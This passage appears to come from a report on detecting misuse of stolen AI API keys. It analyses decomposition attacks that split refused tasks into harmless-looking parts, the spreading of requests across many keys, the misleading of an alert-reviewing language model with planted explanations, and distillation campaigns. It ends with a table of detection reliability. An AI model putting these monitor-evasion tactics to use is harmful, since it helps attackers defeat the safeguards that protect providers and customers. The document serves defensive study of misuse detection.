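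A thief who sends only a small share of the traffic will find it hard to corrupt the profile. With 0.5% of the traffic, the thief can move this kind of profile by only about 0.005 radii. Moving it further requires sending more, which makes an early alarm more likely.

### Tasks split into harmless-looking parts

Some thieves may try to make each request look innocent. They can split a forbidden task into questions that a model will answer, then combine the answers elsewhere.

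Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much splitting a question into parts helps in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They wrote 50 difficult multiple-choice biology questions that well-protected models refuse and weak models usually get wrong. A weak model then broke each question into parts, put the parts to a strong model, and worked out an answer from the replies. Compared with asking the strong model directly, this raised the share of correct answers from 1.3% to 45.3% for GPT-5 and from 3% to 41.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Guessing would also get some multiple-choice questions right, so the real gain in ability is smaller than these numbers suggest.

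The separate parts were harder for detectors to recognise than jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into answering a forbidden question. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore recommend detectors that consider a user's earlier requests together with the new one. They found such detectors promising, provided the user keeps the same account.

A thief who uses one stolen key meets that condition, because all the parts end up in one customer's record, but they are mixed with the customer's own requests. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* includes a deliberately hard test in which every second request is harmless and unrelated to the task. On a busy stolen key, the customer's traffic provides far more such requests, and the thief doesn't have to write any of them.

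Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, tested a harder case, in which the parts of a task arrive under identities that the provider can't connect. They built 91 tasks that models refuse when asked directly and divided them into 365 parts. They also collected 11,393 honest requests for the same kinds of help. They allowed a defence to block at most 1% of these honest requests and 0.5% of ordinary unrelated traffic.

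All ten defences tested, including one with a perfect list of which part each request would provide, either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many honest requests. On types of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of the attacks succeeded at the first attempt, and all had succeeded by the second.

Sun and colleagues also proved that reading the requests more carefully can't solve this problem. If three accounts each ask for one part, the provider's records look the same whether the accounts belong to three unconnected programmers or to one attacker who will combine the answers.

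Stolen keys may still be detectable, because in their theory a defence can work when honest requests for a particular part come from recognisable, long-standing groups of users and the attacker's requests come from new ones. A customer's baseline profile gives the provider similar information. A request for code that lists open network ports is harmless in itself but would be new for a dental chain. The profile would add almost nothing for a coding platform, which gets such requests all the time. Nobody is known to have tested this use of customer baselines against split tasks.

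Even in the favourable case, an attacking program that could try repeatedly and learned only from which requests the defence allowed or blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who stuck to a fixed approach. Raising a silent alarm instead of visibly blocking suspicious requests gives a thief less to learn from, but it also lets those requests through.

Some evidence from Canale's simulated company suggests that connecting weak signals helps. When Canale let suspicion about one person, device or program spread to others connected with it, the share of attacks found across several systems rose from 62% to 81%, with the same signals and the same ten false alarms a day.

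The improvement may not carry over to new kinds of attack. Canale's complete system found 61% of attacks in the main simulations, but only 17% when tested on attack types that Canale had kept out of the tuning. Attackers could also mislead the language model that reviewed alerts if they wrote innocent explanations into text they controlled, as a thief could in a prompt. The complete system limited the damage by sending the most serious alerts straight to human analysts, regardless of the model's assessment.

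### Many keys at once

A thief who spreads requests over several keys accounts for less of the traffic on each one. If a thief sends four requests an hour through one booking assistant's key, the alarm comes after about 20 requests. If the thief instead sends one request an hour through each of four similar keys, each key lasts 63 hours on average before the alarm, and about 256 requests get through in total.

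If the provider knew that the same thief was using all four keys, it could add their scores, and the alarm would come after about 16 hours and 64 requests. Without knowing which keys to combine, it would have to check every possible group of four. A million keys form about 4 × 10²² such groups, and each could raise a false alarm. To avoid getting more false alarms than before, the provider would have to raise the threshold so far that detection would take about 60 hours, hardly less than watching each key separately.

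The provider therefore needs another clue that connects the keys, such as a shared network address. Anthropic's investigations of distillation (training a model on a rival model's answers) show how useful these clues can be.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation campaigns by three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The companies collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. One resale service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

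Many of the prompts looked harmless, such as an instruction for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Anthropic says the pattern became clear when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. Its investigators connected the accounts through network addresses, payment methods, matching timing and other metadata. Some metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot.

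By September 2026, Anthropic had found further campaigns, by seven Chinese companies in all. The largest, which it attributes to Alibaba, made over 151 million exchanges between May and July. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an average of under 860 each. In another case, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts. If it spread the requests evenly, each account sent about six a day, fewer than the dental assistant sends in a minute.

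When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Anthropic now tries to work out which organisation is behind a set of accounts so that it can act against all of them together.

These cases are good evidence that a provider can find a campaign even when each account does very little, but weaker evidence about stolen keys used for hacking. Most of the accounts Anthropic describes were fraudulent from the start, so their requests were not hidden among an honest owner's. Distillation also needs an enormous number of answers, which leaves many traces to connect, whereas an attack on a single hotel chain may need only a few hundred. Anthropic's reports also leave out any campaigns whose accounts it failed to connect.

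The French-speaking hacktivist is the closest real example of mimicry across many stolen keys. The same software rotated all the keys, so requests on different customers' keys may have shared an address or other traces of that software. Anthropic hasn't said whether such traces led to the hacktivist's discovery.

### Expected reliability

The ratings in the table are inferred from the calculations and evidence above. They apply to a provider that can sort requests by subject. The last column gives the closest available measurement.

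| Thief | Booking assistant (inferred) | Coding platform (inferred) | Security firm (inferred) | Closest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the baseline | High | High if the bill or traffic jumps, otherwise moderate | High if the bill or traffic jumps, otherwise low | Liu and colleagues caught every batch in which an attacker sent 25% of the queries to a model |
| Matches volume and timing | High, within minutes or hours | Low to moderate | Low | They caught 93.7% of batches when the attacker sent 10% |
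| Also keeps hacking requests rare | Moderate, after days and dozens of requests | Very low | Very low | They caught 59% of batches when the attacker sent 5%, a much larger share than a patient thief's |
| Does work that resembles the customer's | Rarely applies, since hacking doesn't resemble bookings | Close to zero | Close to zero | Maxion and Townsend's detector accepted 60% of impostors' blocks of commands for the person who was easiest to imitate |
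| Splits a task across many keys | Moderate if the provider can connect the keys, otherwise low | Very low unless the provider can connect the keys | Very low unless the provider can connect the keys | At least 99% of split tasks succeeded at the first attempt when the defence could not connect the identities and had not seen that type of task |
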